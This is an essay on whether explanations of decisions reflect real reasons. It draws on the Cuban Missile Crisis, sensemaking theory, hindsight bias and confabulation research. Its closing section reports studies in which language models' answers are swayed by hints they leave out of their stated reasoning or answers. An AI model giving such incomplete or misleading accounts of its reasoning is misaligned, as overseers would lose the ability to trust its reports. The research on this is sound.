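In the rational account, the United States compared six options and chose the best, a blockade. If it did nothing, nobody would believe its warnings again. The missiles would be ready to fire before diplomacy produced anything. A secret offer to Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, was pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would pit American soldiers against an estimated 20,000 Soviet troops (there were in fact about 43,000). An air strike would kill Russians and might miss some of the missiles. A blockade was firm but left the next move to Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. If it came to a fight, the United States was much stronger in the Caribbean.

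The organizational account explains why these options looked as they did. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force worked from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and came up with a strike of at least 500 sorties that would also hit airfields and storage depots. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to require extensive bombing. ExCom dropped the surgical strike, which no one had examined carefully, before it emerged that moving a missile took about six days.

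The Navy also had its own plan for a blockade. Kennedy is said to have ordered the Navy to move the line closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison concluded that the Navy had probably left the line where it was, based on the position of the first ship it boarded, though he admitted that what happened was not entirely clear.

In the bargaining account, Kennedy had to act because of his position at home. Congressional elections were weeks away, his opponents were calling him weak on Cuba, and he had publicly committed himself to act if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles there. At first he wanted an air strike. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, initially argued that the missiles made little military difference, but he turned to the blockade when he saw that Kennedy wanted a strong response. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected that a surprise attack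 would be another Pearl Harbor, and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen joined them. The president trusted these three advisers most, and he got on less well with those who favoured bombing. Allison thought the air strike might have been chosen if any one of several such factors had been missing.

### Where the accounts compete

All three accounts seem to fit partly because they answer different questions. The rational account covers the advantages of a blockade over an air strike. The organizational account helps explain why the surgical strike was missing from the list of options and why the Navy ran the blockade as it did. The bargaining account explains how supporters of the blockade won the argument. All three can be true together, since the advantages of a blockade could hardly have persuaded Kennedy unless somebody had pointed them out. Much of the rivalry disappears once the question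 includes a contrast case, as in "why a blockade rather than an air strike?"

If a surgical strike was feasible, Kennedy rejected it partly because his advisers wrongly told him it was not. In that case, the rational account is right about the reason he acted on but leaves out where the false belief behind it came from. The furniture maker's head of purchasing was in a similar position when she acted on a rumour that the hinge firm was about to go bankrupt.

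The accounts also differ on whether anyone chose the blockade. Allison wrote that when officials bargain, their separate contributions often add up to something none of them would have chosen. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, reply that this does not describe the blockade, because Kennedy and his closest associates favoured that option and he did not accept it as a compromise with the others. They also ask why a president would need to bargain with people he had appointed and could dismiss. Allison himself quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that at the height of the crisis, the decision "was now up to one single man."

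Bendor and Hammond's argument is more convincing. Kennedy's advisers helped change his mind, but a person who acts differently after hearing the arguments has still made a decision. The recordings also support their view. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the historical research, Morgan (2023) concludes that ExCom members gradually came to favor the blockade, with the president in the lead.

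But the recordings do not show the orderly weighing of options that the rational account describes. Morgan describes work by the sociologist David Gibson, who studied how ExCom's members spoke to one another, including who interrupted whom. Nobody could show that a blockade alone would make Khrushchev remove the missiles. Gibson argues that the group could agree on one only by avoiding or dropping discussion of some of its risks. One risk was that if the blockade failed, the United States might have to bomb missiles that were by then ready to fire. The advisers also knew which way Kennedy was leaning, and this shaped the discussion. Kennedy chose the blockade for reasons, but a list of its pros and cons would make the decision look better considered than it was.

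### How different are the models?

The accounts may also all seem to fit because Allison did not define his models precisely enough to tell them apart with evidence. Bendor and Hammond tried to classify the models by their assumptions. A model can have one decision-maker, several who share goals, or several whose goals conflict. The decision-makers can be perfectly or imperfectly rational, with complete or incomplete information. This gives twelve possible types.

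Allison's rational model is easy to classify because it has one perfectly rational decision-maker with complete information. His organizational model seems to be about people with limited abilities who share goals, but he also describes organizations defending their own interests against each other. His bargaining model seems to be about shrewd players with conflicting goals, but he also describes them misunderstanding each other and overlooking things. The organizational and bargaining models can therefore fall into the same category, with several imperfectly rational decision-makers who have conflicting goals and incomplete information.

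In the organizational account, the Air Force's estimate is the product of an old plan and a manual, while in the bargaining account it is an argument that supporters of the blockade used to make Kennedy doubt the air strike. Evidence about the estimate fits both accounts, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

Bendor and Hammond also found that some of Allison's general claims do not follow from his models. Allison argued that organizations behave predictably, with each year much like the last, because they follow simple rules. But a simple rule can produce very erratic behaviour. If *x* starts at 0.4 and the rule is to repeatedly replace *x* with 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*), the next five values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the sequence never settles down. An organization that suddenly does something new may therefore still be following its old rules.

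The bargaining model has the opposite problem, because it leaves almost nothing out. It covers officials' positions, personalities, skills, debts and misunderstandings. Allison used the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials' views follow from their jobs. But McNamara, who ran the Defense Department, was at first among the least warlike participants, while many of the officers under him wanted to attack. Someone using the model can attribute this to his personality. A model that can explain any exception this way will fit almost every case, so its fit is weak evidence that it is right.

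Many readers of *Essence of Decision* concluded that the rational model explains the crisis badly. Bendor and Hammond think the comparison was unfair, because Allison's version leaves out uncertainty and barely considers how an opponent might respond. They give an example of what a fuller version could include. Suppose the United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, with these payoffs to itself:

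| | Missiles in Cuba | No missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Close inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Casual inspection | −1 | 2 |

The Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if the inspection is casual. If either side settled on one course of action, the other would take advantage of it, so the only stable solution is for both to be unpredictable. With these payoffs, the Soviet Union installs missiles with a probability of 3/5. Close and casual inspection are then both worth 0.2 to the United States, so it gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

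In this game, the Soviet Union has a good reason to be unpredictable. But if it installs the missiles, it has no reason for choosing that over holding back on that occasion, even though it is perfectly rational and knows everything about the game. This qualifies the textbook picture, in which a rational choice always has a reason.

Allison revised the book with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999, when much more evidence was available. Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, acknowledges the book's influence but argues that the new edition doesn't explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

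### What later records ruled out

Historians could still test particular claims even though the models were loose. Kennedy's associates wrote most of the early accounts. From the 1980s on, American archives released transcripts of the recordings Kennedy had secretly made, and veterans of the crisis from the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba met at conferences and compared their memories. Some of what Allison had written turned out to be wrong.

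His 1968 paper gives several reasons why the United States did not trade its Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba. A crisis was no time for concessions, the offer might tempt the Soviet Union to demand more, and European allies would conclude that the Americans would sacrifice their security. The paper also states that Kennedy had already ordered the Jupiters withdrawn. But according to Morgan, Kennedy had let work on their launch sites in Turkey continue after a tense meeting with Khrushchev in 1961, because withdrawing the missiles might have looked weak.

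Kennedy did make the trade. In the recording of 27 October he keeps returning to it, while most of his advisers want to offer only a promise not to invade. That evening he told a few of them that he would give up the Jupiters, and swore them to secrecy. According to the National Security Archive, there was also a plan for U Thant, the head of the United Nations, to propose the trade publicly so that Kennedy could accept it, but Khrushchev agreed before it was needed. The arguments against a trade were sensible, and an analyst using the rational model could easily have taken them for Kennedy's reasons for refusing one, when in fact he had agreed to it.

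Allison also argued that the Americans found the missiles on 14 October, and not weeks earlier, because intelligence organizations were following their established routines. Morgan's review suggests almost the reverse, that the Americans might have found them in September if they had kept to their routine. For months, U-2s had flown over the middle of Cuba twice a month. Then a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August, and China shot down another on 8 September. On 10 September, the day after the first missiles arrived, a small group led by Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped the direct flights and allowed only flights along the edge of the island.

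This delay can therefore be traced to a decision made on a specific date for a specific reason. Allison's bargaining account came closer to this explanation because it included officials' fear of losing another plane. It is less certain who made the decision, but Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* attributes the halt to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, who wanted to avoid incidents. Allison blamed the last ten days of the delay on a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over who would fly the plane, while Morgan mentions several days of cloud.

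The organizational model explains another American failure better. In January 1961 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had secretly stationed medium-range missiles in East Germany two years before. In September 1962 the agency's experts judged that sending such missiles to Cuba would be unlike anything the Soviet Union had done. They had apparently not seen the earlier report, which a government with a single mind would have known about.

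Allison's best-known scene also needs correcting. In his version, McNamara went to the Navy's headquarters to ask how it would stop the first ship. Admiral George Anderson waved a manual at him, and McNamara retorted that he didn't care what John Paul Jones, a naval hero of the American Revolution, would have done. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who was there, remembered instead that Anderson swore and brought up John Paul Jones, while McNamara kept his temper. He also recalled that an officer briefed McNamara every half hour afterwards. Gilpatric's memory may be no better than anyone else's, but if the briefings took place, the Navy was easier to control than Allison implies.

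### One author or several?

On the morning of 27 October, ExCom was discussing a rambling letter in which Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles from Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade. Then a more businesslike letter arrived, which also demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The change raised the question of whether the Soviet government was acting as one. Morgan reports that scholars are now sure Khrushchev wrote both letters. Just after sending the first, he read a translation of a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who suggested trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey, and he decided to ask for more. For years, people had thought that Khrushchev wrote the first letter alone and that his colleagues, wanting more, wrote the second. That explanation, based on bargaining among Soviet leaders, fitted the change of tone very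 well.

The same day, a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Nobody in ExCom could explain why the Soviet Union would do this while it was offering a deal. In this case, several people were making the decisions. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on the U-2s, but the crew expected an invasion and asked headquarters for permission to fire. The commander was out, and his deputy gave permission.

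Khrushchev's two conflicting letters and the shooting down of an American U-2 both looked like inconsistent behaviour by one government. Khrushchev had changed his mind between the letters, while Soviet officers shot down the plane against his orders. Inconsistency alone is therefore weak evidence that several people were responsible. Historians could tell these cases apart only because they eventually learned who had written the letters and who had given the order to fire.

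### Khrushchev's reasons

Historians have had less success explaining why Khrushchev sent the missiles at all. An early American study ruled out the defence of Cuba as his objective, because he could have achieved it with far fewer missiles of shorter range. It concluded that he wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons. Bendor and Hammond point out that this reasoning is flawed, because a person may choose a poor way to achieve a goal they care about.

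The inference also depends on Khrushchev having planned carefully, and there is now good evidence that he did not. He claimed to have had the idea during a visit to Bulgaria in May 1962, and he did not consult his intelligence analysts about it. According to HistoryNet, when he told his colleagues, his deputy Anastas Mikoyan objected that Cuba had no good place to hide missile launchers because its palm trees gave little cover. Khrushchev went ahead, hoping that the palms would be enough. In 2023 the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok described a badly planned deployment, drawing on files about the operation that the Russian defence ministry had released the year before. Khrushchev may well have wanted to protect Cuba and, because he planned badly, chosen a way of doing it that made an American attack more likely.

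Morgan lists five motives that historians have proposed for Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. He may have wanted to narrow the American nuclear lead, defend Cuba, score a success after several failures, retaliate for the American Jupiter missiles, or gain something to trade for a Western withdrawal from Berlin. Few historians now support the Berlin explanation, because nobody has made a persuasive case for it and Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis. Morgan says that Allison's original book favoured it, but Bendor and Hammond, who quote the book in detail, report that Allison chose the balance of nuclear weapons as his explanation.

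Of the four remaining motives, Morgan ranks the nuclear balance and the defence of Cuba highest but doubts that either would have been enough on its own. Radchenko suggests that Khrushchev may not have separated his motives, since the same missiles could discourage an invasion and narrow the American lead. If so, even a complete record of his thoughts would not show which motive was *the* reason.

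## Are reasons given afterwards discovered or constructed?

If Khrushchev never separated his motives for sending missiles to Cuba, he could not later have remembered which was the main one. He would have had to work out an answer when asked, though it might have been sincere. Karl Weick, an American organizational psychologist, thought people in organizations often act first and work out afterwards what they were doing.

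Weick called this *sensemaking*. In 2005 he, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld defined it as a continuing process in which people look back and develop "plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020) repeats the definition and describes a cycle in which people turn a confusing flow of events into hunches, put the hunches into words and act on the words, and their actions change the flow of events.

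Suppose the furniture maker's orders for hinges stopped because of separate choices by a designer, a clerk and a buyer, none of whom meant to drop the hinge firm. Some weeks later the head of purchasing notices that the payments have stopped, and her boss asks about it. She looks for cues and finds two late deliveries in the spring, but doesn't think of the new cabinet door, which is another department's business. The late deliveries suggest a story in which the company moved away from an unreliable supplier. Other stories would also have fitted, but this one satisfies her boss, so she puts it in her quarterly report. The next time she reviews the suppliers, she starts with their delivery times.

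In a 1969 book, Weick called the stages of this cycle *enactment*, *selection* and *retention*. In enactment, people's actions create part of the situation they then have to interpret. In selection they choose an interpretation, and in retention they keep it. The story has to be plausible enough for people to carry on and has to satisfy whoever they answer to, but it doesn't have to be true.

### A strong claim and a weak one

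Weick's theory can support two claims. The strong claim is that the reason did not exist until somebody gave the account. The weak claim is that accounts tend to make events look more coherent and better justified than they were, whether or not anyone had a reason at the time. In the example above, the strong claim is true. If the head of purchasing had dropped the hinge firm because of a rumour, and later remembered late deliveries as well, only the weak claim would be true.

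Weick often writes as if the strong claim held generally. He holds that we can know what we have done only after we do it, and that people's everyday actions create an order that is then "read off retrospectively as justification". But one of his examples counts against the claim. He dreamed he was on a stage with a table full of magic tricks, most still in their wrapping. He performed the two he knew, tipped the rest into the audience and hurried out before anyone could ask, "what was that all about?" Weick points out that the audience could take this for a publicity stunt, an accident or another trick, but he also says he did it to let them figure out the tricks for themselves. So the magician apparently had a reason all along, even though the audience had to construct an explanation. A defender of the strong claim could reply that Weick supplied this reason after waking up, and nothing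 in the story rules that out.

Weick also praises Scott Snook's analysis of how two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook argues that the pilots did not "decide" to pull the trigger, and that it is better to ask how they understood the situation. Asking that question helped him see that he might have made the same mistake. But asking what the pilots thought they saw is a way of finding their reason. They fired because they thought the helicopters were hostile, so, like Othello, they acted on a false belief.

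### Did the jurors know their grounds?

The best-known evidence for the strong claim comes from juries. In the mid-1950s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel and his colleague Saul Mendlovitz listened to recordings of jurors in Wichita, Kansas, deciding what harm someone had suffered, who was to blame and what would put it right. Officially, jurors reach a verdict by establishing the facts and applying the law. Garfinkel reported that the jurors did not really know what made a decision correct until they had made one. They then went back to find what had led to it, and put this in the order that an official decision ought to have.

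In interviews, the jurors could state the official rules, such as putting sympathy aside, but could not describe the common-sense rules they had mostly relied on. It seemed to Garfinkel that a person is "95 per cent juror before he comes near the court". Readers cannot check these claims, because the published study does not quote the deliberations or the interviews.

The psychologists Reid Hastie and Nancy Pennington reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their *story model*, jurors build a story from the evidence during the trial, learn from the judge which verdicts are possible, and choose the one that best fits their story. After the 1995 O. J. Simpson trial, they used the model to explain how evidence such as DNA tests and Simpson's history of domestic violence affected the jurors. If the model is right, a juror who votes to convict already has an explanation of the crime, and it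 is one of the actual reasons for the vote.

Both accounts could be correct, because the story model is about individual jurors and Garfinkel described what jurors did together. Twelve people may each have a story before they vote and still have to work out afterwards what the jury's grounds were. The three judges in the contract case would have to do the same if asked for the court's reason.

### Knowing how things turned out

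The weak claim is easier to test. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, studied how knowing an outcome changes people's judgments of what led to it. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only this passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave one of four possible outcomes as the true one, so three of these groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been in the light of the passage. These were the averages for the war, with 20 students in each group:

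| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, which gave 24 such comparisons. All of them showed *hindsight bias*: students who had read that an outcome happened thought it had been more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

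Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. The average was 4.3 among students told no outcome, 5.8 among those told that the British had won, and 4.1 among those told that the Gurkhas had. Someone explaining a British victory would therefore probably mention the officers' caution, though it would not have stood out to someone predicting the result.

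The students could not set aside their knowledge of the outcome. Fischhoff told 80 others an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, but the average difference was still 9.2 points. When 94 more students had to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome, the average difference was 8.7 points.

Attempts to repeat the second of these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful attempt from 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures. One is *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), which tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. The effect was only 0.12 when all its comparisons were pooled. The other failure may be the same experiment, since its author describes the result in almost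 the same words. The bias is probably real, but its size in tasks like this is uncertain.

Fischhoff's students judged events they had no part in, and nobody asked them for reasons for their own actions. Still, the experiments fit the weak claim much better than the strong one. Fischhoff could measure a distortion only because people have a view of such events before they learn the outcome, and that view differs from the one they later think they would have had.

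William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued in 1988 that knowing the result similarly affects how observers judge managers. Observers who know that things went badly look for wrong actions, flawed analysis and mistaken perceptions, and usually find some. If things went well, they see accurate perceptions and good analysis. What they call an error may have looked normal to everyone at the time, as Diane Vaughan found when she studied the warning signs that NASA came to accept before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that after the event a signal "is always crystal clear". The CIA's 1961 report of Soviet missiles in East Germany, for example, looks like an obvious clue to anyone who knows what happened in Cuba.

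### Inquiries make sense of events too

The people who run official inquiries know how things turned out, and they have to produce an account that the public will accept. In *Authoritative sensemaking in a public inquiry report* (2004), the management scholar Andrew Brown analysed the Cullen Report on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where explosions and fire killed 167 people in 1988. He argues that inquiry reports are narratives that follow strict conventions and impose a single version of events on readers, and that their writers use devices to make them seem true and so strengthen their authority. Brown made similar studies of the inquiries into Beverley Allitt, a nurse who murdered children in her care, and the collapse of Barings Bank.

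This is a good reason not to treat an inquiry's report as a neutral record of what people were thinking. A readable narrative has to connect events that the participants may never have connected. But Brown's analysis does not show that the Cullen Report is wrong, since an accurate report would probably use the same narrative conventions as an inaccurate one. According to the report, workers on the night shift started a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing. Whether they knew is a question of fact, however the report presents it. Readers do not always accept the official version either; after the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989, bereaved families contested it for years.

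### Foresight, accuracy and early records

Sandberg and Tsoukas found in *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective* (2014) that only a handful of researchers had engaged critically with Weick's approach. An obvious difficulty is that people also make sense of things before they act. Weick himself describes how firefighters prepare for a wildfire. They post lookouts and stay in contact because they trust what they know about the fire, and they arrange safety zones and at least two escape routes in case they are wrong. If someone later asks why the crew had two escape routes, the crew can give the reason it had beforehand and doesn't need to construct one.

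A plausible account can also be accurate, and people may learn something useful from an outcome. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has already seen four wars like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge should think such victories more likely than before. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments from 2023 in which hindsight bias went together with better estimates of things people had not judged before. If the hinge firm went bankrupt and the head of purchasing said she had seen it coming, she might have become better at spotting a firm in trouble even if she was exaggerating how worried she had been.

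Stopping at the first plausible story is risky, though. In Butcher's 2026 article on Weick, the organizational scholar Sally Maitlis says such a story can reduce anxiety but can also make leaders less receptive to information that does not fit. For years, people accepted a plausible but false story about who wrote Khrushchev's second letter.

The best protection is a record made before anyone knew the outcome. In early 1972, just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. The researchers needed the original answers to discover that people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

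Emails, drafts and forecasts can do the same for an organization. If the head of purchasing wrote in March that the hinge firm was her most reliable supplier, her later story about late deliveries looks doubtful. She may have written the email to please somebody, but she could not have fitted it to an outcome that nobody yet knew.

### Why a false account can still matter

A false account of the past can still affect what an organization does next. Weick compares sensemaking to a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the sociologist Robert Merton's original example, a false rumour that a bank is failing starts a run on it. Weick also cites a 2009 article by Wilkinson on intensive care. If doctors predict that an infant born after 22 or 23 weeks of pregnancy will almost certainly die, they may withdraw life support, and the infant's death then seems to confirm the prediction. Often nobody can know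 how likely the infant was to survive with full treatment.

People can make a prediction come true by acting on it, but nothing the furniture maker does now can change why it dropped the hinge firm. Suppose everyone there wrongly believes that the reason was late deliveries. The company starts recording delivery times, its buyers warn other suppliers that they will lose contracts if they are late, and a year later it drops a screw supplier for being late. Lateness is then an operative reason for dropping the screw supplier, and it may even pass the procedural test for being the company's own reason, although it played no part in the hinge decision. An investigator who compared the two cases would see a consistent policy and would probably conclude, wrongly, that it was already in place when the company dropped the hinge firm.

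## Do individuals know their own reasons well enough to set the standard?

If a lone carpenter had stopped buying from the hinge firm, its owner could have asked her why and would have expected her to know. People who demand a reason from an organization usually assume that a single person in its place could give one. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1970s, and researchers now run similar tests on AI models.

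### Identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it.

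In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent, for which the expected answer was Tide. On average, memorizing the related pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, for example, or that their mother used it.

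Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to how they make choices. They proposed that people explain their own behaviour much as a stranger would, by asking what could plausibly have caused it. On this theory, the explanation will be right if the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier supports this theory. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. Most missed one of the solutions until Maier casually set a cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said that his hint had helped. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one, yet all of them credited the twirling. Their answers were *confabulations*, meaning sincere but ill-grounded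 explanations of their own conduct.

None of this shows how often people confabulate, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Early critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report. When the critics reanalysed a related experiment, they found clear evidence that people did have some access to their own mental processes.

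The shoppers may also have been less mistaken than they seem. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people inspect goods from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen the last ones. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that, if so, the shoppers may have been right to deny that they chose by position. A shopper who thought the last pair had the finest knit had an operative reason for choosing it, even if she thought so only because she saw it last. Position was then a cause of her choice but not her reason. The same may be true of the buyer who reordered hinges from the top of the list on her screen. She could truthfully say that those hinges looked like good value, though she might have thought the same of whatever came first.

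### Explaining a choice one did not make

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the late 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one such patient, known as P.S. They showed a chicken claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but when they asked why he had chosen it, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

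P.S. did not hesitate or say that he didn't know. But the speaking half of his brain had never received the information it needed, which is not true of most people who explain a choice. A company's press officer is more like him, because she may have to explain a decision made at a meeting she did not attend, using only what she knows about the company.

Healthy people can also defend choices they did not make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but on three pairs he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. One man said he had chosen a woman partly because he liked earrings, but the woman he had really chosen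 wore none.

The researchers called this *choice blindness*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but lacked an experimental programme to continue its work. They meant choice blindness to provide one.

In later experiments, how often people noticed a swap varied a good deal. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers altered people's ratings of how sympathetic something was, and participants noticed 41% of the changes. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers secretly moved people's answers on a questionnaire by more than half the length of the scale. People corrected 61% of the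 altered answers, though most thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Participants in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* also detected 61% of the changes, but they noticed only 19% at the time and reported most of the others in retrospect.

Choice blindness does not show that people are wrong about their reasons when nobody has tricked them. The man who mentioned earrings might have given an accurate answer about the photograph he had chosen. The stakes were also low, and few people expect a researcher to trick them. More troublingly, the 2005 study found no clear difference in emotion, specificity or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. A listener therefore cannot assume that a confident, detailed answer is true.

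Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people may come to prefer the option they wrongly believe they chose. If so, a false reason for one choice may guide the next one, as the furniture maker's story about late deliveries did.

### What people do know

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices closer to ordinary decisions. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Afterwards, participants stated how much weight they had given each attribute and what method they had used to choose.

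The researchers then estimated participants' actual weights and methods from their choices. Someone who weighs every attribute multiplies an option's value on each of the nine attributes by that attribute's weight, adds up the results, and picks the option with the higher total. Only 40% of participants chose this way. The others took shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone weighed every attribute, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

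In these results, a correlation of 1 means that the stated weights rose and fell exactly in line with the estimated ones, and 0 means that they were unrelated:

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named the right method (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

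These people could have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, as a stranger might. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to infer the weights accurately. The participants still did better, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because it suggests that people know something about their choices that an observer does not. The results also surprised specialists. A sample of 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes, and senior professors predicted 0.32.

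However, the conditions favoured accurate explanations, because participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, explained their choices soon afterwards, and had a list of the attributes in front of them. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate, so an investigator cannot identify accurate witnesses by asking people how well they know themselves.

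The two bodies of research are compatible. A person can know that the kitchen mattered more to her than the traffic without knowing that she favoured whichever home she saw last. Self-reports are most accurate when someone has just chosen between clear options and is asked about considerations she was attending to. They are poor guides to influences that people don't regard as reasons, such as the order of the options, hints and the presence of others. Bibb Latané and John Darley, for instance, found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are other witnesses. Participants in their experiments denied that the others had made any difference, however the researchers put the question.

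On the day she chose a supplier, the furniture maker's head of purchasing could therefore probably say whether price had mattered more to her than delivery time. She would be much less reliable on whether the layout of her screen had affected her, or on what she had thought a year earlier.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

Language models explain themselves as readily as people do. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that these explanations are often plausible but may have nothing to do with the computation that produced the decision. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 with models that are now out of date. They showed the models several solved multiple-choice questions in which the answer was always (A), then asked a new one. The models chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it. The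 researchers read 426 of these explanations for wrong answers and found one that mentioned the pattern.

*Reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer, also often omit what influenced their answers, although they seemed likely to do better. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put hints into questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

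More recent work suggests that evidence of what influenced a model appears more often in its reasoning than in its final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that hints moved 12 reasoning models to the hinted answer between 20% and 45% of the time, depending on the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model with downloadable weights. The hint came up in the reasoning in 87.9% of cases, but in the final answer in only 32.9%. The first figure overstates how often models acknowledged the hint's influence, because it is based on keywords, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it determined the answer. Still, a record of only the final answers would have left out most of the evidence.

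Even the full reasoning can mislead a reader about what produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important the steps in a model's reasoning look with how much they affect its answer. In one test of 100 questions, adding a cue that suggested an answer made the model switch to that answer in 58 cases. In another 37, the model had already given that answer without the cue. In both groups, far fewer of the written steps affected the answer when the cue was present. A reader could therefore find a sound argument for a correct answer and wrongly assume that the argument had produced it.

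Training might make models more likely to mention what influenced their answers. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training method and gives examples in which a model trained with it mentions the hint that influenced its answer, while a model trained by another method adopts the same wrong answer without mentioning the hint. One hint was a block of invented data that labelled a wrong answer "peer-reviewed". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works. The model that mentions the hint also still gets the answer wrong.

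### Asking a model for its weights

Adam Morris also worked on *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on the question about weights. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. They gave each character random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

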